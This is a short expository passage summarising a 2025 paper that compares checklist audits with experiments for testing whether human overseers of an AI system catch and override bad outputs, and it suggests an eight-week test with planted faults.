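Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways of testing compliance. An auditor could use a checklist of items such as whether the overseer has had training, knows about over-reliance and has a stop button. The checklist is cheap, but an overseer could meet every item and still miss every fault. Or an organization could run an experiment in which its overseers monitor a system for a set period, and record whether they detect bad outputs and override them correctly. This measures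 what the law is meant to achieve, but it takes money and expertise, and the results may not carry over to another job. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two by running an experiment where the checklist leaves doubt.

The eight-week test with planted faults is one affordable way to run such an experiment. An organization would have to decide for itself what catch rate is good enough and repeat the test when the AI system or the reviewers change.
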